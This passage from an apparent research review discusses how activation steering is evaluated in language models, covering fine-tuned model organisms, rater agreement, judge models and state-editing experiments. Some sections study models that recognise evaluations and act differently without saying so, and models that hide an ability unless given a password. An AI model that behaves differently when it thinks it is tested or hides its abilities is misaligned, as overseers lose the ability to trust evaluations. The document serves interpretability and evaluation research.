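Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the model's predictions. They replaced each organism's value along the direction of the average difference with the original model's value on the same input. This made the organisms worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama organisms also became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests they had learned to treat every text as if it were about the planted subject. The result for Gemma on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing values along random directions did similar damage. Random replacements had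 almost no effect on the other two models.

So a steering method can pass a test on a model organism by picking up this constant trace, without finding how the model produces the behaviour in the situations that trigger it. The problem may be much smaller in ordinary models. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models with broad chat training.

They recommend mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Even one unrelated passage for every ten about the planted subject made the traces much weaker. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm this as a general rule. They compared the oracle's accuracy with and without mixing in eight cases, using equal amounts of both kinds of data. Mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two cases, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally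 strong with and without mixing. In the earlier experiments, mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in Llama, and a weaker belief should leave a weaker trace. That can't be the whole explanation, because the traces also faded in the other two models, where the beliefs weakened much less.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, give three reasons for caution about narrowly fine-tuned models. The training data don't constrain behaviour outside the narrow subject, the subject may become unnaturally prominent in the model's activations, and the learned behaviour may be fragile. As counterarguments, they note that companies sometimes deploy narrowly trained models, and that a future model with a harmful goal might represent that goal constantly, in which case a prominent trace would be realistic.

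One reader replied that every kind of training after pretraining is narrow and that the most advanced models have the same problems. The chat-trained models are evidence against this, at least for readable traces. Another reply came from a researcher who had worked on models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In a small experiment, the hiding was more fragile when it came from fine-tuning than when the model learned it from the start. The researcher therefore guessed that their published estimates of how many examples it takes to recover a hidden ability were two to ten times too low, but not a hundred times. On that view, a fine-tuned organism can still be used for a rough estimate if the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

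### A marker for recognising tests

With quirks about cakes or submarines, the researcher knows that the quirk is present but not whether it is active on a given prompt. Language models sometimes recognise that a prompt is a test and behave differently, without always mentioning this in their written reasoning. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted a label for each prompt showing whether the model had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional X100 family of models that print the sign § whenever they recognise an evaluation. Further training taught the model to print the sign in its answers without discussing the matter in its reasoning.

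They then tried to switch the marker off by steering. They built the steering direction using the model from before the training and 16 pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a real user and another announcing an evaluator. In a first search over layers and strengths, the best setting cut the marker from 98.2% to 76.0% of answers on a set of general-knowledge questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. A finer search, with 500 questions instead of 200, found a more effective setting, which cut the marker from 98.1% to 46.6% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Slightly more strength cut the marker to 29.6%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

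The first search had already tried the layers and strength that later gave 46.6%. It presumably rejected them because accuracy on 200 questions appeared to fall by more than the permitted five points. If so, much of the apparent weakness came from noise in the accuracy test.

The same setting had very uneven effects on other datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers with the marker when the system prompt identified the model as an X100, and when the researchers also steered the model or added a sentence to that prompt.

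| Prompts | No change | Steered towards deployment | Told it is deployed with a customer | Told it is not being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 99.9 | 79.1 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
| WildChat, real users' requests | 14.8 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

Steering looks strong compared with the deployment prompt, since it reduced the marker more on every row, but weak compared with the prompt in the last column, which reduced the marker to below 1% on all 16 datasets. The model is therefore clearly able to stop printing the marker. The deployment prompt is arguably the fairer comparison, because the steering direction comes from contrasts between evaluation and ordinary use. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a model can be in use by a customer and under evaluation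 at the same time, so telling it that it is deployed gives it no strong reason to drop the marker, and the same could be true of steering.

The marker is also an imperfect label for what the steering was meant to change. Donnelly and colleagues checked it against the reasoning of the original Qwen model, which still mentions tests openly. The organism printed the marker 72.4% of the time when the original's reasoning had described the prompt as looking like a test question, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. It printed the marker only 10.6% of the time when that reasoning had expressed suspicion that somebody was evaluating the model's behaviour, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. The marker therefore mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question, so it might stay on a multiple-choice question even if steering convinced the model that it was talking to a real user.

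The marker can also be absent when it should be present. On two sets of agentic tasks, the organism printed it in at most 6.3% of cases, even when the prompt stated that it was under evaluation. The researchers attribute this to the tasks' format, which was very different from the training data.

The experiment shows that this direction gives partial control over the marker. It doesn't show whether the steering failed to change the model's recognition of tests or changed it without affecting the marker. Reading the activations didn't settle this either. The best probe's median score for predicting the marker was 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the steering direction itself scored 0.49 when used as a probe at the same position. All the probes came from the model before its training, so they may have measured a kind of recognition that the marker doesn't track.

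Applying the same steering to the original Qwen model would help to separate the explanations. For 34.5% of the MMLU questions and 44.5% of the BBH puzzles, its reasoning includes a remark that the question looks like a test. If steering removed these remarks but not the organism's marker, the marker would be the more likely cause. If the remarks also continued, the steering would probably be too weak. Rewriting exam questions as ordinary requests would be another check, because it removes the cue that the marker seems to depend on without changing the subject matter.

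## Human judgment and judge models as the reference

The § marker is easy to count, but most steering targets produce nothing similar to count. For example, a person, or a judge model in their place, has to decide whether an explanation of how to boil an egg sounds formal. That judgment then serves as the reference, so if it is unreliable, a bad edit can pass.

A rater may have to answer three separate questions about a steered text: whether the target shows in it, whether it is still a good text, and whether the change is what the researcher expected from the feature's label.

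Steering can have a clear effect on a text but make it less fluent. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four diffusion language models, which write a passage by refining all of its words together over many steps. In one test, they steered a model called DREAM towards sports. A classifier labelled the results as sports with 100% confidence, but a judge model gave them an average fluency of 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means gibberish. An edit can also have a clear effect and leave the text fluent, but not match the label of the feature that was edited. For example, if a feature labelled "optimism" made a model write fluently about gardening, the label would be wrong.

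### Setting up a rating study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature labelled "formal language" makes answers more formal. For each of 200 prompts, the researcher could collect an answer from the unedited model, one steered with the feature, one steered along a random direction, and one from a model prompted to write formally. The raters should read these in random order without knowing which is which, a practice called blinding, because people who know that a text is steered may look harder for formality.

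A success rate is hard to interpret unless raters also judge unedited answers and answers steered along a random direction. In a hypothetical example, if raters call 70% of the answers steered along the chosen direction formal, 40% of the unedited answers, and 45% of the answers steered along a random direction, only 25 percentage points depend on the chosen direction.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a judge model label 1.4 million steered outputs, covering 150 targets and 50 prompts. Some prompts produce the target without steering, as when a request to summarise an academic paper gets a formal answer, so they excluded every combination of prompt and target that the judge had already passed at zero strength. This avoids crediting steering with what the model does anyway. But it also makes the success rate without steering zero by construction, so that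 rate can't show how often the judge finds a target that isn't there. Lapses of this kind could be measured by having the judge label outputs steered along a random direction.

Raters also need a rubric, which defines each score. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a relevance score of 0 means that the answer has nothing to do with the instruction, 1 that the connection is slight or indirect, and 2 that it is clear and direct. Fan and colleagues instead combine the target and the quality of the text in one label:

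| Code | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under-steered | The answer makes sense but lacks the target |
| 1 | Successful | The answer makes sense and shows the target |
| 2 | Over-steered | The answer is empty, nonsensical or no longer addresses the prompt |

Averaging these codes would be a mistake because the best result is in the middle. A method that under-steered half the time and over-steered the other half would average 1, the same as a perfect method. A short program could check some of the targets, such as writing in uppercase or using exactly three bullet points, more reliably than a judge could.

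Small changes may not show up on a three-point scale. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, steered answers to questions about climate policy towards one of four values, such as social justice or concern for future generations. Absolute scores were too coarse to detect the shifts in emphasis (R² was below 0.03), so they used paired comparisons. For each of the four values, three judges read the steered and unedited answers to the same question and chose the one that placed more emphasis on that value. If steering had no effect, the judges would choose the steered answer about half the time.

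The directions for the four values overlapped considerably, so Pan and colleagues also tested a correction that removes the part of the edit lying along the other three directions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B on 200 questions.

| Steering | Steered answer wins on the target value | Wins on the other values |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% |

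Pan and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first, which gives about 6 points without the correction and 14 with it. Most of the gain comes from a drop in the second figure. A result of 42.9% means the corrected answers placed less emphasis on the other values than the unedited answers did. If the claim is that steering leaves the other values alone, the ideal figure is 50%, and the corrected method is further from it than the uncorrected one. Under this subtraction, an edit scores higher if it suppresses the other values, which the user may or may not want.

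A rating study should also cover many prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the same direction can work on one input and fail on another, even when it is well aligned with the target, because each input combines the target with other concepts differently. If they are right, a study in which ten raters all read the same five answers could assess those answers well but would show little about how the edit works on other prompts.

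### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 answers is formal:

| | Second rater: formal | Second rater: not formal |
|---|---|---|
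| First rater: formal | 40 | 10 |
| First rater: not formal | 10 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 80 of 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater calls half of the answers formal, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 for "formal" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "not formal", or 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

Kappa can be much lower for the same raw agreement if one rating is very common. Suppose both raters say "formal" for 78 answers and "not formal" for 2, and they disagree on the other 20, ten each way. They still agree on 80%, but each now says "formal" 88% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12², or about 0.79. Kappa falls to 0.05. The raters have shown that they can both recognise a formal answer, but not that they can agree on which answers aren't formal. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a sample with similar numbers of apparent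 successes and failures.

### How closely judge models match people

Zhou and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 outputs chosen to cover all four models and all five fluency scores. Two authors marked whether they accepted each of the judge's labels, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Property | Agreement between the two people | Kappa | Judge matched their final verdict |
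|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 98% | −0.01 | 99% |
| Topic (sports or not) | 95% | 0.43 | 97% |
| Formality | 87% | 0.31 | 89% |
| Fluency, 1 to 5 | 66% | 0.24 | 73% |

Zhou and colleagues reasonably rely on the raw agreement of 98% for sentiment, despite the low kappa. We would get the same kappa if each person had rejected just one label and the two labels were different. Chance agreement would then be 0.99² + 0.01², or 0.9802, slightly more than the observed 0.98, so kappa would be just below zero.

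A bigger concern is that the two people were responding to the judge's labels instead of rating the texts independently. Someone who would have given a text a fluency of 3 might well accept the judge's 4. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore probably higher than they would have been with blind ratings, and the figure for fluency was still only 73%.

The overall figure for formality also combines two very different results. The two people accepted 99% of the judge's "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. These figures imply that the judge labelled about 23 outputs informal and that the people rejected about 10 of those labels. Zhou and colleagues steered their two larger models towards informality, so the judge was least reliable on the label that would count as success. This matters less because their main style score came from a separate classifier, but the judge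 provides only weak support for that classifier's results on informal text.

Fan and colleagues ran a larger check, in which they gave three people 600 outputs to label, 100 for each combination of three models and two steering methods. Kappa between the people's labels and those of the judge, GPT-5-nano, was 0.83, which is strong agreement, especially with three possible labels. This result would be easier to interpret alongside the agreement among the three people, because 0.83 could be close to the best that any judge could achieve or well below it.

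A check with 50 outputs and one rater would provide much weaker evidence. If the judge matched the rater on 45 of them, agreement would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 98%. With only one rater, nobody could tell whether the judge or the rater was wrong in each of the five mismatches.

### A judge as noisy as the people it matches

A judge model may seem good enough if it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. But that can be a low standard. Suppose two people's scores have a correlation of 0.6, as do the judge's scores and either person's. Take the average score from a very large panel as the right answer. If the raters' errors are unrelated, one person's scores have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the right answer, and so do the judge's. Averaging the scores of five people would raise this to

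√(5 × 0.6 / (1 + 4 × 0.6)) ≈ 0.94

The judge model can therefore replace one person but not the panel. Running it five times would help only to the extent that its errors differ between runs.

When a judge's error rates are the same for every method, the differences between methods usually look smaller. Suppose method P succeeds on 40% of prompts and method Q on 60%, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures. The measured success rates would be 48% for P and 62% for Q, so Q would still score higher, but by 14 percentage points instead of 20.

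A judge that is more lenient towards one method's failures can reverse the ranking. If P fails by repeating a keyword and the judge accepts 60% of such texts, P's reported rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 72%, and P appears to beat Q.

This danger is realistic. Zhou and colleagues state in their instructions to the judge that "match match match" is about sports. That label correctly records that the target topic is present, and they scored fluency separately. But someone who reported only the topic label would count the repetition as a success.

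Automatic measures of quality can miss the same failure. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and low perplexity normally goes with fluent writing. In three of the four models, the rank correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency score was between −0.77 and −0.88. In the fourth, LLaDA, it was +0.21, because strong steering made the model repeat itself and repetitive text is easy to predict. The share of distinct word pairs isn't a reliable substitute across models either, since it tracked fluency very closely in LLaDA (0.93) but not at all in MDLM, the smallest absorbing-type model (−0.06). DREAM's gibberish about sports passed that model's quality limit, a perplexity below 100.

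### Changing the judge

Fan and colleagues also compared GPT-5-nano's labels with those of the more capable GPT-5.5. Kappa was 0.74, lower than the 0.83 between GPT-5-nano and people. If both judges called 40% of outputs under-steered, 20% successful and 40% over-steered, chance agreement would be 0.36, and a kappa of 0.74 would correspond to agreement on about 83% of outputs, so changing the judge would change the label of about one output in six. Average success rates in the study ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method, so changes on this scale could alter them considerably.

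The problem grows when the judge also helps choose the edit. Fan and colleagues tried 45 strengths for one of their steering methods and counted a prompt as solved if the judge accepted the output at any strength. If the judge wrongly accepted 2% of failures, and its errors were independent, a prompt on which every strength failed would still have a 60% chance of passing (1 − 0.98⁴⁵). Outputs at neighbouring strengths are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the search will still tend to find the judge's mistakes as well as real successes. Having a person or another judge check the selected outputs would give a fairer estimate.

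In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose the intervention strength on one set of instructions and scored it on another, so the final score doesn't benefit from a strength that happened to suit the first set. But the same judge scored both sets, so a strength that exploits a bias in that judge would score well on both. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, so neither a judge nor a person could have detected text that would have become incoherent later.

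### Feature labels as expectations

Researchers who steer a feature to see whether it has the effect they expect usually base that expectation on the feature's label. A person or a language model writes the label after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. The label therefore describes what activates the feature, while steering tests what the feature makes the model write.

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has separate vectors for detection and steering. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the decoder vector is the direction d that steering adds. Training encourages the two vectors to work together but doesn't make them equal. This may be why the AxBench features that were better at detection, with an average detection score of 0.917 instead of 0.695 (0.5 is chance), were no better for steering.

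AxBench's automatically written labels had other weaknesses as descriptions of what steering should produce. The labels for Gemma-2-2B describe features of the base model, but Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version. Fan and colleagues chose not to use these labels because many are too specific to fit a wide range of prompts. One label is "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", and it is hard to say what a successful answer about boiling an egg would look like with that target.

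Even a correct label for a feature can mislead in a new setting. Zhou and colleagues first looked for formality features in sentences from news articles and readers' comments. When they used these features to steer LLaDA as it wrote short reviews, the model produced loops of "president of the Senate". The features distinguished formal from informal news text, but partly through the vocabulary of government. The researchers then selected new features using film reviews. This gave them far fewer examples, since a classifier found only 263 clearly informal reviews among 20,000, but the examples matched the kind of text the model was writing.

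The same study suggests that the gap between detecting and steering depends on the model. In MDLM, sentiment was easiest to detect in layers 8 to 11, but steering worked best in layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, the later layers were better for both.

Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing the directions that best detected a value as causally inert. These directions were almost perpendicular to those computed from the model's activations while it was told to emphasise that value. But their own ratings don't support the claim. On Llama-3.2-3B, answers steered along a detecting direction won 55.5% of comparisons on the target value, about the same as the 55.2% for answers steered along the other kind of direction without correction. So a direction that detects a value well can also steer towards it, even when it differs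 greatly from the direction normally used for steering.

To test a feature's label, a researcher could show raters pairs of steered and unedited answers and ask them to choose the label from a list of five. Raters who guessed would be right 20% of the time. This test is stricter than asking whether an answer is "formal", because people often find a quality once someone has named it. A second group could describe the difference in their own words before seeing any labels. If they kept mentioning government vocabulary rather than formality, the researcher would learn that the label was wrong and what the feature does instead. The researcher would then need to test the new description on new prompts, since it came from the old ones.

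Choosing the steering strength whose effect best fits a label also makes a researcher more likely to confirm that label. When Jørgensen and Hansen looked for obvious flaws in AxBench's ratings, they picked examples at random and chose strengths that gave a visible effect, whether or not that effect matched the label.

### When the text is all that matters

Raters can't tell from a text how the model produced it. For example, one edit might make the model represent "keys" as singular, so that it chooses "is" in the usual way, while another might raise the logit of "is" at the last layer. Both edits produce "The keys near the cabinet is", so careful raters would give them the same score. High agreement among raters, as measured by kappa, is therefore not evidence that a feature plays its supposed role in the computation.

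This limitation doesn't matter for claims about usefulness, where human judgment has an advantage over every other reference. A counterfactual prompt shows what the model would have written in another situation, and a fine-tuned model shows what training would have produced, but neither shows whether the result helps anyone. If an edit is meant to make explanations easier to follow, the people who read those explanations should judge whether it does.

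The choice of raters also matters. Pan and colleagues give the example of a question about investing in nuclear energy. An economist might want costs and timelines, while an advocate for environmental justice might want to know which communities would live near the plants. A better rubric would not remove the disagreement between their ratings, because each wants a different answer. Averaging their scores would hide this difference, so the researcher should report their ratings separately.

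One person would need about six years of full-time work to read the 1.4 million outputs that Fan and colleagues collected, at 30 seconds each. A judge model is therefore the only practical way to compare thousands of settings, but people can still make the final comparison. Suppose economists read 200 pairs of answers, one from the steered model and one from a prompted model, without knowing which is which, and prefer the steered answer in 120. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the edit is probably useful to them even if its label is wrong.

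## Testing whether later computation uses the edited value

An edit might make the model treat "keys" as singular, or it might only raise the logit of "is". A researcher can distinguish the two by repeating the edit on a prompt where the subject's number affects a different word choice. After "The keys fell off the table because", a model that treats the subject as singular should prefer "it" to "they". If the edit only raises the logit of "is", the model would still prefer "they".

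Board games suit this approach because the rules determine every consequence of a change. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of Othello moves and edited its activations until a probe classified one square differently. They compared the model's most probable next moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model's moves. Changing one square can affect the legality of several moves, so an edit that merely favoured one move would probably do worse.

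Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in every layer from the middle of the network to the end, because later layers partly restored the square's original value from unedited information. Repeating the edit up to the last layer leaves less later computation that could use the new value. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a similar edit that removes a piece from a chess model's internal board. The edited model sometimes moved pieces onto squares that were empty on the edited board but still occupied on the real one.

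### A lamp with two moves

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) applies the idea to a state that changes step by step. A simpler example than the paper's is a lamp. The move "press" switches the lamp between on and off, "wait" leaves it unchanged, and the model writes the lamp's state after each move. Suppose the model has just written "on", and a researcher edits the activation at that word so that the internal state becomes "off" while the text still contains "on".

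| Next move | Result from "on" | Result from "off" | Result if the edit just favours "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | off | on | on |
| Wait | on | off | on |

If the edit changed the state, the model should write "on" after "press" and "off" after "wait". An edit that just makes the word "on" more likely gives the expected result after "press" but not after "wait", so a researcher who tested only "press" couldn't tell the two edits apart.

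### Editing one hidden bit

In the actual experiment, a state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit. The visible part depends only on which moves occurred, while the hidden bit also depends on their order. Shih and colleagues used two sets of rules for updating the state. One works like turning and flipping a square card, where the order of a quarter turn and a flip affects the card's final position. The other, based on the quaternion group, updates the visible part in the same way but the hidden bit differently.

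They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move before giving its final answer. Then they edited the activation at the token for the current hidden bit, in layer 12:

h′ = h + P(μ(edited state) − μ(original state))

Here μ is the average activation for a state, measured on separate examples, and P keeps only the part in 16 directions chosen to separate the bit's two values. The visible part and the printed text stayed the same.

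The next hidden bit matched the result of applying the move to the edited state in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 91% under the card rules. Edits of the same kind in random directions, or outside the 16 directions, produced a match in about 2% of cases. A useless edit should score near 0 here, because a model that ignores the edit continues from the original state and writes the other bit.

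The researchers ran two more controls to test whether the edit supplied a state or a ready-made answer. In the swapped-move control, they kept the edited state and changed the next move, using only cases where the two moves lead to different bits. The conflicting-continuation control was needed because the prompt lists all the moves before the model starts writing states, so the activation for the current state could already contain the next answer. For this control, the researchers copied an activation from another run that was in the desired state but whose next move led to a different bit. If the activation carried a finished answer, the model should have repeated the other run's next bit.

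| Test | Quaternion rules | Card rules |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| Next bit follows the actual move, not the alternative | 79% | 84% |
| Next bit follows the current move, not the other run's answer | 80% | 90% |
| Next bit follows the edited state when the model writes the earlier states itself | 66% | 90% |

Shih and colleagues report the swapped-move results as gaps of 0.57 and 0.68 between the two possible bits, which correspond to the percentages in the second row. For the last row, they kept only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit (46% of runs under the quaternion rules and 77% under the card rules). The 66% was below the 70% pass mark they had set in advance.

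A second model, Mistral-7B, reached 93% and 94% on the first test and also passed both controls. Models trained only to give the final answer stayed near 50%, as did models not trained on the task. A validation probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because the edited token states the hidden bit, so a probe could read it perfectly in all of these models.

The researchers also masked attention links to find how the edited bit affects the next one. Under the quaternion rules, masking a single link from the current bit to the next state removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the card rules, masking any single link removed at most 24%, but masking four together removed 69%. Masking comparable links from the visible part did almost nothing. This is good evidence that later computation reads the edited value from where the researchers changed it.

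The edited state also carried over to later steps and usually to the final answer. That evidence is weaker, because by then the model had printed the changed bit and could have continued from the text.

The controls also don't rule out an edit that only makes the model reverse its next answer. Under both sets of rules, flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whatever the move, so such an edit would pass all the tests in the table. The lamp example has the same weakness, but adding a third move, "switch on", would fix it. That move leads to "on" from either state, so the model should still answer "on" if the edit changed the state, but would answer "off" if the edit only reversed the answer.

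### Models without a running state

The test needs a state that the model updates as it goes, and Shih and colleagues had to train their models to write one down. Other models may not have one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examined how models follow descriptions of boxes whose contents change. The models worked out a box's contents at the end of the prompt, once the text had made clear which box mattered, instead of building up the state of all the boxes from token to token. An edit to an intermediate state would fail in such a model because the model doesn't keep one.

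A model that keeps a running state can still appear to ignore an edit made in the wrong layer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a possible method in which the first token's state is ready in layer 1, the second token's in layer 2, and so on. Each token reads the previous token's state as soon as it is ready. Editing the previous token's state in a higher layer would then have no effect on the final answer, because the next token has already read the old value.

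When the update rule is unknown, researchers can still compare how internal states respond to different later tasks. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) save an activation and only then choose the next operation, such as comparing, inverting or updating what the model has read. They treat two activations as equivalent if they lead to similar output probabilities across these operations. They used this method to test whether models keep information in one shared form or in separate forms for different operations. They correctly identified the arrangement in 14 of 16 small models built with a known one, but wrongly found a shared form in one of the 12 models that lacked it. Researchers using this method don't need to know the update rule, but they must judge which operations to include, and they can still find a reusable state where there is none.

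### Function vectors on the same task

Shih and colleagues then asked whether adding a function vector, a common form of steering, also changes the state. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced this method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). To build a function vector for antonyms, they gave a model prompts containing pairs such as "hot" and "cold". They looked for attention heads whose average output on these prompts helped the model answer correctly when inserted into prompts with shuffled answers, then summed those average outputs. Adding function vectors to GPT-J on prompts without examples raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

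The same function vector can turn "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small", so it can't work by making one particular word more likely. Later layers must combine it with the input. Shih and colleagues call this downstream control. They distinguish it from changing a state, which requires later operations to treat the edited value as that state.

Function vectors for the quaternion task were built from the outputs of five attention heads and added at the same token and layer as before. They produced the desired next bit in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the state edit. But the function-vector edit was more than twice as large as the state edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 directions that the state edit used.

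Two edits can therefore have fairly similar success rates while changing the activation in very different ways. That difference doesn't prove that the function vector left the state unchanged, since later layers could convert the vector into the state the researchers had found, or the model could store another copy of the state elsewhere. The 64% is also hard to interpret by itself, because an edit that pushed towards one bit regardless of the move would succeed about half the time if both answers were equally common. Applying the swapped-move control to the function vector would be more informative than comparing directions.

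### Comparison with the natural activation

Ordinary language tasks have no hidden bit with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction on these tasks. If steering works by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task normally, then copying that activation should also work, and so should steering with a vector no larger than the natural change.

They used Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each of 64 test prompts per model had a correct version with ten worked examples and a version with the answers shuffled among the examples, such as "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". All edits were made on the shuffled version. The researchers measured how much each edit raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, then divided by the gain from a reference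 edit:

effect = average gain from the edit / average gain from the reference

The reference edit copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt in every layer from the steering layer onwards.

| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activations, all later layers (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation, one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
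| Function vector, working size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the working size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, working size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, working size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

Copying the natural activation in one layer gave less than 2% of the reference gain. The function vector worked only when it was far larger than the typical difference between the correct and shuffled runs (77 times larger in Qwen and 26 times in Llama). So it didn't succeed by recreating the natural activation in that layer. The vector's direction mattered a great deal in Llama, but in Qwen the function vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one, so success there was weak evidence that the vector represented the past tense.

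The one-layer copy may have failed because it was made too early in the network. The attention heads that supplied the function vectors are all in later layers than the ones the researchers edited, so the last token's natural activation may not yet have contained the task information those heads provide. Copying the activation after those heads had acted would be a fairer test. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied 12 tasks in six models and found that, for tasks where steering worked well, patching at certain single layers recovered the answer completely. Full recovery would be expected near the end of the network, where the activation largely determines the next word, so interpreting a success also requires knowing which layer was patched.

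The reference also does not show where the task is stored. It includes the last layer, so the edited run necessarily gives the same probabilities for the answer's first token as the correct prompt does. The comparison shows how much of the total difference an edit removes, but not whether a single natural activation somewhere else could remove it.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the state could be in another layer or token, or spread over several. They also tested only one task and layer per model, which they chose because steering had a strong effect there. The difference between the two models could therefore come from the tasks, layers or steering strengths, and the results don't show how often function vectors behave this way.

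Another experiment tested whether the vector quickly produced a state that could persist without it. The researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the intervening layers had computed from it. In all 14 cases, covering four tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. If early layers had converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived earlier subtraction. But later layers might still have used the vector to compute the answer in a normal way.

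They also gave the models two arbitrary labels for the answers and switched which label was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. The effect of steering didn't follow the assignment, and on average the part of the effect that depended on the assignment favoured the wrong label. The vectors therefore didn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

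Nadaf found evidence against another simple account, that function vectors push the model directly towards the answer's words. Nadaf computed the vectors by subtracting average activations without worked examples from average activations with them. Even when these vectors produced the right answer over 90% of the time, converting them directly into word scores gave an incoherent mixture of words. The vectors worked best in early layers, while the answer usually became readable only near the end of the model. This is evidence that later computation uses the vectors, but it doesn't show that the model uses them as it would use a state of its own.

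### Different vectors with the same effect

A successful steering vector may also be one of many that would have produced the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a first-order approximation. For a small enough steering strength α, the logits after adding a vector v are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

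where o₀ is the unedited logits and J is a matrix that records how each logit responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If there is another vector w for which Jw = 0, then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v and v + w have the same effect on the output. Suppose an activation has three entries and the logits depend only on the first two. Steering with (1, 2, 0) and with (1, 2, 5) would then give identical outputs, and no amount of behavioural testing could show which vector was the right one.

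The argument applies to edits in one layer, within the range where the approximation holds. It also requires a direction that has no effect on the later layers' output for any prompt, because J can change from prompt to prompt. Such a direction may not exist, since the vocabulary has many more entries than an activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have little effect in practice, but they estimated this from how activations vary across 200 prompts. A direction along which activations rarely vary could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they didn't verify the connection between the two.

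Researchers tested the claim by adding random perpendicular directions to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Classifier scores for the trait usually changed little. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations in the main test, but it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness in another test.

The logits differed, however. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the logits 44 from their unedited values, and adding an equally long perpendicular vector moved them by 41. Across all five traits, the added vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

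Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length changed the logits even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one. If the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the added vector would have about 1/√2, or 71%, of the replacement's effect. The ratios in Qwen were between 67% and 73%, so this comparison gives no evidence that the model is insensitive to the added directions.

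The experiments do support a weaker claim, that a trait score can't identify a unique direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) reported a compatible result in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors from seven types of prompt and found that the vectors often pointed in different directions, but no type of prompt was clearly better. A researcher who called one of these vectors "the formality direction" because it made text more formal would have no behavioural reason to prefer it to the rest.

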